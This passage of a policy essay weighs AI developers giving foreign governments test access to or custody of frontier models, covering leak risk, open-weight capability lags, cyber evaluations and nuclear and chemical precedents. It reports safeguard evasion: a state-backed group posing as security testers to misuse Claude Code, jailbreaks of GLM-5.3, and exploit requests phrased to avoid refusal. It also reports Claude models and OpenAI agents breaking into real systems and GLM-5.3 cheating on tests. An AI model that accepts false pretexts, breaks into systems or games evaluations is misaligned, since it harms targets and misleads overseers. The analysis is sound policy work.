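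The breach gives some support to those who worry about foreign testers, because the intruders reportedly got in through a contractor hired to evaluate models, and a government institute may hire contractors too. It also shows that a developer can cancel a login only after it learns of the misuse. Anthropic acted quickly once it knew, but the intruders had two weeks before that. Nothing in these accounts implicates a government tester, although the US National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI already had access to Mythos by then, according to reports cited by SiliconANGLE.

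David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that each additional person made a leak more likely. He also said that China must already have breached the model, but he was guessing from how easily the forum's members had got in. His main point is sound, but six officials add little risk to a group of thousands unless they are much more careless or much more attractive to spies.

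From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic also unknowingly gave roughly 50,000 workers for outside vendors access to its models with the biological filters off, because of a setting meant only for internal use. Many of the vendors had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated weapon-makers Anthropic worries about. The company later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. Any estimate of the risk that a vetted government team adds has to start from this baseline, although Anthropic has since closed the gap.

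### Copies passed on by authorised recipients

At least two sets of model weights have leaked through recipients the developer had chosen to trust. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week a copy was circulating on a file-sharing network. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. RAND cites the two episodes as at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of leading models.

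The *International AI Safety Report 2026* nevertheless found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. That finding is consistent with the leaks if theft means breaking in, since the recipients of these models had their copies legitimately. The leaks are better evidence about custody than the Mythos breach, because neither company could get the files back.

Some security failures at testers, such as AISI's July 2026 incident, are not leaks and shouldn't count towards the chance that a spy gets the model. Private evaluators have had similar failures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a misconfigured third-party test environment for three incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems.

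A government tester's lack of publicly known breaches would not prove much about its security either. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Whether some governments are softer targets

Some governments are easier to spy on than others, and developers should take that into account. National rankings are a poor way to identify these governments. The 2024 Global Cybersecurity Index, published by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, placed Brazil, Ghana, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Rwanda in the top of its five tiers, alongside the United States and Britain. Many of the poorest countries were in lower tiers.

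The index scores a country's laws, technical institutions, strategy, training and international cooperation, largely from information that governments supply. It measures a country's commitment to cybersecurity, not whether an intruder could read one office's email. An office may be more secure than its country's score suggests, as a central bank might be, or less secure, like a testing unit that keeps its notes on a shared drive. The score doesn't cover who administers a testing unit's network, how its staff log in or whether its contractors meet the same standards.

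The African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa is a common example of a soft target. China paid for the building and a Chinese company built it. In January 2018 the French newspaper *Le Monde* reported that for five years the headquarters' computers had sent data to servers in Shanghai every night. China denied it. If the report is accurate, the hostile service had a way in through the equipment and didn't have to defeat the organisation's defences. That would be a strong reason to ask any applicant who built and maintains its network. The report is weak evidence about Kenya or Senegal, because their agencies have their own buildings and suppliers.

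In August 2016, an unidentified group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools taken from the NSA, one of the best-funded intelligence agencies in the world. One of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and attackers used it in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017. According to RAND, WannaCry infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries and NotPetya cost more than $10 billion. The CIA also lost a collection of its hacking tools in the same period, and WikiLeaks began publishing it in March 2017.

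Despite these leaks, the NSA's defences are surely better than those of the African Union, which was reportedly easy to penetrate. But the NSA also holds more that is worth stealing and attracts the most capable thieves. The harm from a leak depends on what the holder has, and the NSA had working attacks against software used all over the world. Less than a decade after the leaks, it was reportedly among the first agencies with access to Mythos Preview. Anyone who would refuse a government access because of a past compromise would have to refuse the United States too.

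It is fairer to judge the unit that would do the testing than its whole country. RAND's SL3 measures require suppliers' security to be commensurate with the organisation's own, and a developer can apply the same principle to recipients. For query access, it could ask for hardware login keys, a list of named users, dedicated computers, and the same rules for contractors as for staff. It could also ask who supplies the network, where the unit stores its notes and how quickly it would report a lost device. Custody of the model would require evidence of protection at least equal to the developer's own, confirmed by an outside team that attacks the unit's systems. An agency that fails can correct the faults and apply again, which it can't do if the objection is to its country's average security.

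### Spies with ordinary accounts

A hostile state may be able to misuse a model without a leak. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it called GTG-1002 and judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. The group got into a small number of them. It used ordinary accounts and posed to the model as a security company doing legitimate tests.

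Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes further cyber cases from December 2025 to August 2026. All involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, which have stronger safeguards against harmful cyber work. Restricted access may also have helped protect Mythos. However, the finding covers only what Anthropic detected, and in April the company needed an outside tip to discover that contractors were using Mythos Preview.

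If a model is due for general release in three weeks, refusing a foreign institute early access keeps little from a spy service that can open accounts under false names. Mythos 5 is a harder case. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that Fable 5, which is more widely available, has the same weights as Mythos 5 but broader filters. A spy with a Fable account can therefore query the same model but must find a way around the filters. A government tester with the safeguards off wouldn't have to, and neither would a thief with the tester's login.

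### The arithmetic of more holders

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each holder of a secret has a 2% chance of leaking it in any year, and that one holder's leak makes another's neither more nor less likely. The 2% is an invented figure. The chance that none of *n* holders leaks is 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. Now add ten governments:

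| Number of holders | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Expected leaks in a year |
|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 12 | From about 4% to 21.5% | From 0.04 to 0.24 |
| From 200 to 210 | From about 98.2% to 98.6% | From 4.0 to 4.2 |

Adding ten governments multiplies the chance of at least one leak more than fivefold in a group of two and barely changes it in a group of 200. For a developer with 200 partners, adding ten governments therefore adds little risk, but only if the first leak does all the damage, as when someone posts the weights online for anyone to download. If every leak does separate damage, the expected number of leaks is the better measure, and it rises by 0.2 a year in both cases.

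Few organisations hold a closed model's weights, so giving governments custody of them resembles the move from 2 holders to 12. A single leak of weights can also be irreversible, and both facts support caution about custody. Many more organisations have logins, including the 200 or so in Glasswing, but the developer can cancel a stolen login. On the invented figures, giving logins to ten governments would add 5% to the expected number of stolen logins. The 150 organisations that Anthropic added in June would have added 15 times as much.

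In practice, some governments are more likely to leak than others. If each of the ten newcomers had only a 0.5% chance of leaking, the total for all 12 governments would be 8.7% instead of 21.5%. At 10% each, it would be 66.5%. Adding a single newcomer with a 20% chance to the original two would bring the total to 23.2%, which is higher than the total after adding ten newcomers at 2% each. A developer therefore gains more from identifying and rejecting the one careless applicant than from keeping the number of governments low.

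Leaks are also not independent. If all 12 holders used the model through the same hosting company, and only a break-in there could expose it, the chance of a leak would stay at 2% however many joined, although one break-in might expose everybody's work. Thieves also choose their targets. A thief who fails against the developer may try each partner, so a newcomer with the weakest defences in the group could add far more risk than its own 2% suggests. A newcomer better defended than several existing partners would add little to the risk from that thief.

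These calculations fail if they mix account breaches with weight thefts. Anthropic (2026), in a proposal for AI legislation, lists the unauthorised removal of a model's weights as a separate critical safety incident. The Mythos Preview breach counts as one account breach and, as far as anyone has reported, no weight theft. That Mythos leaked on its first day with about 50 partners doesn't show that ten more governments with query access would soon lose the weights, because they would never have them.

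## What refusal delays and what it costs the country refused

A leaked model adds little danger if anyone can download an equally capable one a month later. Refusing a government access mainly buys time, so its benefit is roughly

benefit = *T* × *h*

where *T* is the number of months until attackers could get the same capability elsewhere, and *h* is the harm that the refusal prevents in an average month of that time. Attackers who already have another route don't count towards *h*, and *h* is small if this government was unlikely to leak or misuse the model in the first place.

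Attackers who seek similar capabilities elsewhere usually have to use an open-weight model. A rival company's closed model may be just as capable, but attackers who use it must get past its safeguards and may lose their accounts.

### How far open-weight models trail

Estimates of how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones in 2026 range from about two months to about eight. The research organisation Epoch AI measures the gap with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In May 2026 it calculated that the gap had averaged four months since January, up from its October 2025 estimate of three months. The scores behind these averages are imprecise. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with a margin of error from 148 to 159 that includes the closed GPT-5.5's score of 158.

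UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured only cyber skills. The institute gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and longer attacks on simulated networks. It tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and concluded that open models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

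CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro more broadly, using nine benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. From the results, it estimated an ability θᵢ for each model *i* and a difficulty δⱼ for each task *j*. The model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. CAISI placed V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which is about eight months older. GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, had more than ten times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

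CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses the same method. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch analysis from October 2026, gives the newest cyber estimate, which is for GLM-5.3.

| Open-weight model | Tester and material | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | DeepSeek, on benchmarks it chose | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 months |
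| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five fields | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | UK AISI and CAISI, cyber tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all fields | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Barry, cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

The widest disagreement, two months versus eight for the same model, comes from the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek reported benchmarks on which V4 Pro scored well. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and included two that aren't public, which would have been hard for a developer to train for. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that outside companies hosting open models may run them badly, which would overstate the gap. CAISI avoided this problem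 by running the Chinese models on its own servers.

The rest of the spread reflects real differences between skills. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier on cyber tasks than overall, and closer on short cyber tasks than on long attacks. AISI treats results from the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

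GLM-5.3 shows that other developers can catch up unevenly. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic in late September, reported that the model, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits (working attacks on a software flaw) without help. On a test using flaws in the Chrome browser, it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In June Anthropic had still expected other companies to take six to twelve months to produce models of that class.

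Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its alarm deserves some caution, although CAISI had already judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security company Irregular got a less dramatic result. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multistage attack scenarios, a pattern that closed models first showed with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. That puts GLM-5.3 about eight months behind closed models on long attacks.

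So six months is a reasonable planning figure for cyber capabilities, with a likely range of four to eight months. It would be a mistake to apply this estimate to other dangers, and AISI says its cyber results don't support inferences about other capabilities.

### The UK attack range

The calculation also needs *h*, as well as *T*. For cyber, the best public evidence on *h* comes from "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulated attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It was the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. If the release of any equal model ended the delay, keeping Mythos Preview from the public would have caused a delay of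 only about two weeks.

The comparison is unfair to Anthropic, however, because the public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards, so a criminal with an account had a capable model that would often refuse to help. Safeguards can fail, as they did with the GTG-1002 group, but they slow attackers down and make them easier to detect.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came much closer to ending the delay. Moonshot launched it on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model took over the network in one of ten attempts and that its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. By then, one closed model was succeeding in six of ten attempts and another in seven.

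Ten attempts are too few for a close comparison. A model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15% of the time, so Kimi K3's single success doesn't prove that it is weaker than Mythos Preview was in April. Its average progress, 17 steps against 22, suggests that it is weaker. It also failed to achieve the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, on any of the 41 browser flaws. The best closed models achieved this on an average of 20.

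UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. The simulation had no defenders, so we can infer little from the result about a bank whose staff monitor its systems overnight, but more about a district hospital with old software and no security staff.

Attacks of this kind can also be cheap. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, given public information about two known flaws, built a working Chrome exploit in eight hours for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention. The refusals built into an open model are a weak obstacle. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks that didn't state a malicious purpose. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.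 In June, hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how to jailbreak GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

A few months' delay is useful in cybersecurity because it gives defenders time to repair software, which AISI calls "preparation time". The delay is much less useful in a country whose defenders don't know what to prepare for, so refusing a government access can reduce the value of the delay that justifies the refusal.

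### Biology

The worst case in biology is an engineered pathogen, which could kill far more people than a network attack and could not be fixed with a software patch. The evidence on whether AI models make such a pathogen more likely is mixed.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 novices, run between June and August 2025. One group could use AI models and the other only the internet. Both attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, including cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.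 Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but their data were compatible with anything from a modest reduction (0.74 times) to a large increase (2.62 times).

So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect on the whole workflow. The trial tested novices, and a trained biologist may benefit either more or less from a model. The models tested are also more than a year old. A government deciding on access to a late-2026 model can conclude from the trial that good test scores don't translate directly into laboratory success, but not that the newer model is safe.

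The models look far more capable on written tests. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that they outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work and answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry. Developers have been cautious. OpenAI treated GPT-5, released in August 2025, as highly capable in biology even though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic has been similarly cautious in using biological filters.

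Nobody has published lag figures for dangerous biological help comparable to those for cyber. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but it didn't check whether the answers were right. *T* is therefore unknown for biology, and *h* could be anything from negligible to enormous. That uncertainty is a good reason to be stricter about biology than about cyber, but not to refuse a cyber agency, because the developer can leave the biological filters on while the agency tests for attacks on networks.

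### What the refused country loses

A government with early access to a model can get faults fixed before the public encounters them. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Britain's AI minister said the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading systems with their developers to find and fix weaknesses "before they are widely used". Countries without early access share much of this benefit, because when AISI finds a jailbreak and Anthropic closes it, users in Lagos are protected too. The same goes for the flaws that Glasswing partners find in widely used software. A government that objects to being excluded should therefore count as losses only the benefits it doesn't get from others' testing.

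A country refused access loses advance warning. An agency that learns before release that a model can take over weakly defended networks can repair its oldest servers first. If it learns this only on launch day, it starts later, and nobody abroad will check the software that only its own country uses, such as a tax portal or a national payment system.

Widely used software is also a risk when users are slow to update. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, to protect people still on the old version. AI models are eroding that protection. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 worked from Firefox security fixes that were public in the code but hadn't yet reached users. For six releases, it turned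 them into exploits that needed a single click from the victim, at roughly $1,000 each. A ministry that updates its browsers twice a year needs to know as early as possible that such exploits have become cheap.

Some faults go unnoticed because nobody with access looks for them. None of the five fields in CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers how a model behaves in different languages, and the mathematics questions come from American student competitions. That is reasonable for an American institute measuring the gap between American and Chinese models, but it leaves open whether a model still refuses harmful requests in Amharic, or whether it gives dangerous advice about a medicine sold under a different name in Dhaka. An institute outside Ethiopia or Bangladesh could add such questions, but it may not know which ones to ask.

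Exclusion also makes open-weight models more attractive. UK AISI lists their practical advantages: users can run them privately, adapt them, and rely on a version that the provider can't change or discontinue. They can also be cheaper. AISI estimated that a full run on its attack simulation cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and roughly $85 with comparable Claude models. Events in June 2026 added a political advantage. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the Lutnick letter told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two best models. A foreign ministry choosing a model that week could see that GLM-5.2, unlike Anthropic's models, couldn't be withdrawn overnight by Washington or anyone else.

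No study has shown that refusing to share unreleased models leads governments to adopt Chinese ones. Worldwide use of Chinese models was already rising rapidly by 2025, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, and low prices are enough to explain the rise. If refusal does have this effect, however, it works against the refuser's own aims. When an agency runs a downloaded model on its own hardware, an American developer can't log its use or ban its account, and any member of the agency's staff could remove the safeguards.

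### Early warnings that help attackers

Supporters of a refusal can reply that early knowledge of flaws helps attackers as much as defenders. The Firefox experiment supports this, because GLM-5.3 needed only the published fixes to build its exploits. A list of unfixed flaws would be even more useful to an attacker. If a government received such a list and took six months to act on it, anyone who broke into its network in that time could steal the list and use it against the government.

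This is a good argument against circulating details of unrepaired flaws, and it applies to the British government as much as to the Kenyan government. Until a flaw is fixed, hardly anyone but the software's maker needs the details. A government can prepare with much less information. AISI published Mythos Preview's success rate on AISI's simulated network within weeks of testing the model, evidently judging that defenders would gain more from the figure than attackers would. A developer could give any government the same sort of summary before release without describing any flaws.

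Speed also matters. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive argues that defences which stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* contrasts this with the view of a critic, Papadatos, that attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware gang changes tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos was arguing against publishing dangerous models, and he may well be right about that. But the slower a hospital is to adapt, the more warning it needs.

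### One model over 34 weeks

Suppose a developer lets selected governments test a model eight weeks before its general release, and an open-weight model matches it 26 weeks after the release. Counting from the first day of testing, the public version comes out in week 8 and the open-weight equivalent in week 34. A national cyber agency needs 12 weeks to repair its payment system once it has good evidence of the danger.

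| The agency's first good evidence | Repairs finished | Weeks exposed after public release | Weeks exposed after open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own test, week 2 | Week 14 | 6 | 0 |
| A detailed report published at release, week 8 | Week 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Its own test of the open-weight model, week 34 | Week 46 | 38 | 12 |

If someone publishes a good report on release day, exclusion leaves the agency exposed for six extra weeks, during which attackers still face the public version's safeguards. If nobody does, the agency may have to wait until it can download an equivalent and test it without restrictions, and by then everyone else can use it too. Japan's AI safety institute tested GLM-5.3 this way and published its results on 30 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The institute found the model more than twice as good at writing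 attack code as its predecessor, but criminals had been able to download it since the summer.

The refusal denies attackers one route to the model. The benefit depends on the form of access and on the chance of a leak, discussed in the previous section and assumed here to be 1%, an invented figure. If the agency had custody of the weights and thieves stole them on the first day, they would have the model 34 weeks before they could have downloaded an equivalent. Refusing custody denies attackers an expected 0.34 weeks of access, or about 2.4 days. If the agency had only a login, and a thief used it for two weeks before anyone noticed (as long as the Mythos Preview intruders had), the refusal denies attackers an expected 0.02 weeks, a little over three hours.

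If refused, the agency is certain to lose eight weeks of preparation. A week of criminal access to an unrestricted model could easily be more harmful than a week of lost preparation, so comparing their lengths isn't enough. Refusing the login makes sense if the week of criminal access is more than 400 times as harmful (8 ÷ 0.02). Refusing custody makes sense if it is more than about 24 times as harmful (8 ÷ 0.34), which is much easier to believe. These calculations leave out the case where the government itself is the attacker. If it would use the session to find flaws in a neighbour's power grid, the chance of misuse is far higher than 1%, and the flaws would stay useful until someone repaired them.

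The answer changes if no open model follows, which could happen because only a few companies publish models this capable and they may become more cautious. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). AISI is uncertain whether the gap will change.

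Suppose equivalent open weights appear two years after release instead of six months. Stolen weights would give thieves a 112-week advantage, and the threshold for refusing custody would fall from 24 to about seven. The case against handing over a copy would be much stronger, especially for a biological capability that defenders cannot patch against. The threshold for a login would stay at 400, because the developer can cancel a login whether or not an open model ever appears. The refused government could no longer plan to download an equivalent in week 34. For two years it would depend on the developer, or on a government with access, to tell it what the model can do.

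## What nuclear, chemical and encryption controls show about denial

How long a refusal delays access depends on the technology. People who want to keep AI models from other governments borrow the word "nonproliferation" from nuclear policy, where efforts to stop a weapon from spreading have lasted more than 70 years. Nuclear suppliers never relied on refusal alone. They withheld the few technologies that lead directly to a bomb and offered most of the others to countries that accepted inspection.

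### The nuclear bargain

In December 1953, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that countries share the peaceful uses of nuclear technology under international supervision. His programme, Atoms for Peace, led to the creation in 1957 of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries use nuclear technology and inspects how they use it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, made the exchange binding. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and let the IAEA check their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits all members, including the five recognised nuclear powers, to negotiate on disarmament.

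Governments still dispute how much technology the promise covers. Enrichment concentrates the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. Either can supply a power station or a bomb. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Actually, the NPT Doesn't Guarantee a Right to Make Nuclear Fuel*, some countries unsuccessfully demanded a right to the "entire fuel cycle" when the treaty was negotiated. The United States has acted on the narrower reading. Iran Watch's *Letter to Congress on Nuclear Cooperation with Saudi Arabia* notes that for three decades the United States has written its nuclear agreements with Middle Eastern countries to rule out enrichment and reprocessing.

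India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device in May 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common conditions for nuclear exports. The conditions later tightened, as Miller (2017) recounts in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. From 1978 the United States would export only to countries that accepted inspection of all their nuclear facilities, including those they had built themselves, and the group adopted the same rule in 1992.

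In September 2008, at Washington's urging, the group exempted India from that rule. Its members could now sell India civilian reactors and fuel, although India kept its weapons and its military facilities stayed closed to inspectors. Critics had objected since the plan appeared. A critique published by the Carnegie Endowment (2005) warned of "far-reaching and potentially adverse implications" for US nonproliferation goals and noted that US law barred such trade. Supporters replied that the deal would bring more Indian reactors under inspection, which it did. Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty, has not obtained the same exemption. The suppliers showed that they could judge a country individually when they wanted to, even under a rule they had presented as general.

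Nine countries have nuclear weapons and more than 30 have commercial nuclear power plants, according to the Energy for Growth Hub, which campaigns for energy access. The Belfer Center (2025) calls the effort to stop the spread of weapons "mostly successful". Predictions that dozens of countries would have the bomb proved wrong. The Federation of American Scientists credits concerted US action for this, while the Quincy Institute emphasises cooperation between rival superpowers. The number of nuclear states doesn't isolate the effect of denying technology, because inspection, alliances and a lack of interest in the bomb also kept it down.

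### Whether nuclear help spreads the bomb

Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of supplying nuclear technology by comparing countries that received help with countries that didn't. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, studied civilian cooperation. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied "sensitive" assistance, meaning bomb designs, weapons-grade material, or help building enrichment or reprocessing plants. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, in a 2014 article that Miller cites, studied the IAEA's own aid projects. Miller studied power reactors.

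| Study | Data | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | More than 2,000 agreements between pairs of countries, 1950–2000 | Statistical tests; case studies of India and Pakistan | Recipients were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats |
| Kroenig | 156 countries, 12 of which received sensitive help, 1945–2000 | Hazard models, which estimate the yearly risk of an event that hasn't yet happened | Recipients had about eight times the risk of acquiring weapons |
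| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA projects and weapons programmes, 1972–2000 | Logistic regression, which estimates the odds of a yes-or-no outcome | More projects on reactors and nuclear fuel went with a higher chance of having a weapons programme |
| Miller | Countries with and without power reactors, 1954–2000 | Logistic regression | No clear effect on the chance of starting a weapons programme |

Kroenig found the largest effect. In his main model, sensitive help has a coefficient of 2.093, which means about eight times the risk (e^2.093 ≈ 8.1). Among countries that already had a weapons programme, the risk was more than four times as high. Israel's history shows how help could have this effect. In 1958 it had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant, and gave it a weapon design. By 1967 Israel could assemble a bomb.

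The main weakness is that suppliers didn't choose recipients at random. A government that badly wants a bomb will look harder for help and might have succeeded without it. Kroenig tried to correct for this by matching recipients with countries of similar wealth, rivalries and alliances, which made the estimated effect larger, but none of those variables measures how much a government wants the bomb. There are also very few cases. Nine countries acquired weapons in his period, and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive help.

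Fuhrmann concluded that even training scientists or supplying a research reactor makes weapons more likely, and that no form of nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof". Miller objects that many of the agreements in Fuhrmann's data led to very little. More than 20 countries signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor in the period the data cover. Selection is also a problem here, because *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) found that suppliers chose their partners mainly for strategic reasons.

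Brown and Kaplow found that a country with 4.1 fuel-related IAEA projects had a predicted 0.75% chance of having a weapons programme in a given year, compared with 0.14% for a country with the average of 0.7 projects. Once they accounted for these projects, neither civilian agreements nor sensitive help from other countries had a statistically significant effect. The chief objection is that the causation may run the other way, since a country already working on a bomb has good reason to ask for such projects. They accept that this probably happens but argue that the aid contributes to proliferation either way. They quote a former IAEA inspector who said that all the uranium in Pakistan's weapons programme came from sources developed with the agency's help.

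They also describe how poorly the aid was checked. The US government flagged 1,565 IAEA projects between 1998 and 2006 as possible proliferation risks, but for 97% of them it had received only a title. A condition doesn't reduce the risk if nobody has enough information to enforce it. A developer who asks a foreign tester for a one-line statement of purpose would repeat the mistake.

Miller found no statistically significant effect of power reactors on the chance of starting a weapons programme in any of his nine models, and in seven the estimate was slightly negative. In his raw figures, countries with a power reactor running or under construction had a 0.51% chance of starting a programme in a given year, against 0.20% for the rest, but these percentages represent only about four starts in the reactor countries and 11 in the others. Most of the difference disappears once Miller accounts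 for wealth and industrial capacity, since industrial countries are better able to build both reactors and bombs.

He suggests two reasons why reactors haven't led to more bombs. A nuclear power programme attracts inspectors and foreign intelligence services, and it usually depends on imported fuel that suppliers can cut off. When he wrote, 31 countries had nuclear power, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Governments that wanted to pursue weapons in secret did so without building power stations. Iraq acquired enrichment technology in the 1980s largely unnoticed, partly because American analysts expected it to begin with a reactor.

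Miller acknowledges that so few countries have started weapons programmes that his tests could miss a real effect. After accounting for industry, his estimate still allows for 40% higher odds in countries with reactors. He also does not show that uninspected help is harmless, since his explanation depends on inspection and the threat of losing supplies.

These results conflict less than the articles' titles suggest, because Kroenig counted enrichment plants and bomb designs, while Miller counted power stations, most of them under inspection. It is quite possible that enrichment plants and bomb designs spread weapons and that power stations mostly don't. The evidence supports strict controls on the few items that let a country build a bomb. Whether ordinary nuclear cooperation is dangerous remains unsettled, and Fuhrmann's study is the best reason not to assume it's safe.

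For AI, custody of the weights is the closest equivalent to Kroenig's sensitive assistance, because the recipient gets the working capability. Supervised testing is harder to classify. A cautious official could follow Fuhrmann and argue that it teaches testers skills they can later use for attacks, as cyber testing does. But a tester who questions a finished model learns little about how to train one, whereas nuclear training teaches people how to build reactors and handle the materials.

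### Inspectors who don't take the technology home

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for all its members. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, draws inspectors from dozens of countries, so an Indian inspector may enter an American chemical plant. When governments negotiated the convention, companies worried that inspections would expose their formulas, and armed forces worried that they would expose military secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

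The negotiators settled on a procedure called managed access. The convention sets it out in most detail for challenge inspections, which one member country can demand at almost any site in another. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may have the inspectors choose rooms at random instead of opening the whole building, or admit only certain inspectors to a particular area. It can also limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present, so that inspectors can rule out a nerve agent without learning the recipe for a company's new pesticide. A host that withholds something must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way.

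Membership in the Chemical Weapons Convention gives a country no claim to another member's weapons research. Governments still license exports of dangerous chemicals, and since 1985 the Australia Group, an informal group of exporting countries, has coordinated those controls. A country's nationals may therefore inspect a chemical plant even though its companies are refused the plant's equipment. Inspection and transfer are separate decisions, and a good reason to refuse transfer may not justify refusing inspection. Likewise, giving a government custody of an AI model is a separate decision from letting it test the model under supervision.

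The precedent has limits. No member demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the evidence that managed access works comes from routine inspections and practice exercises. The US law implementing the convention also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and forbids sending samples abroad for analysis.

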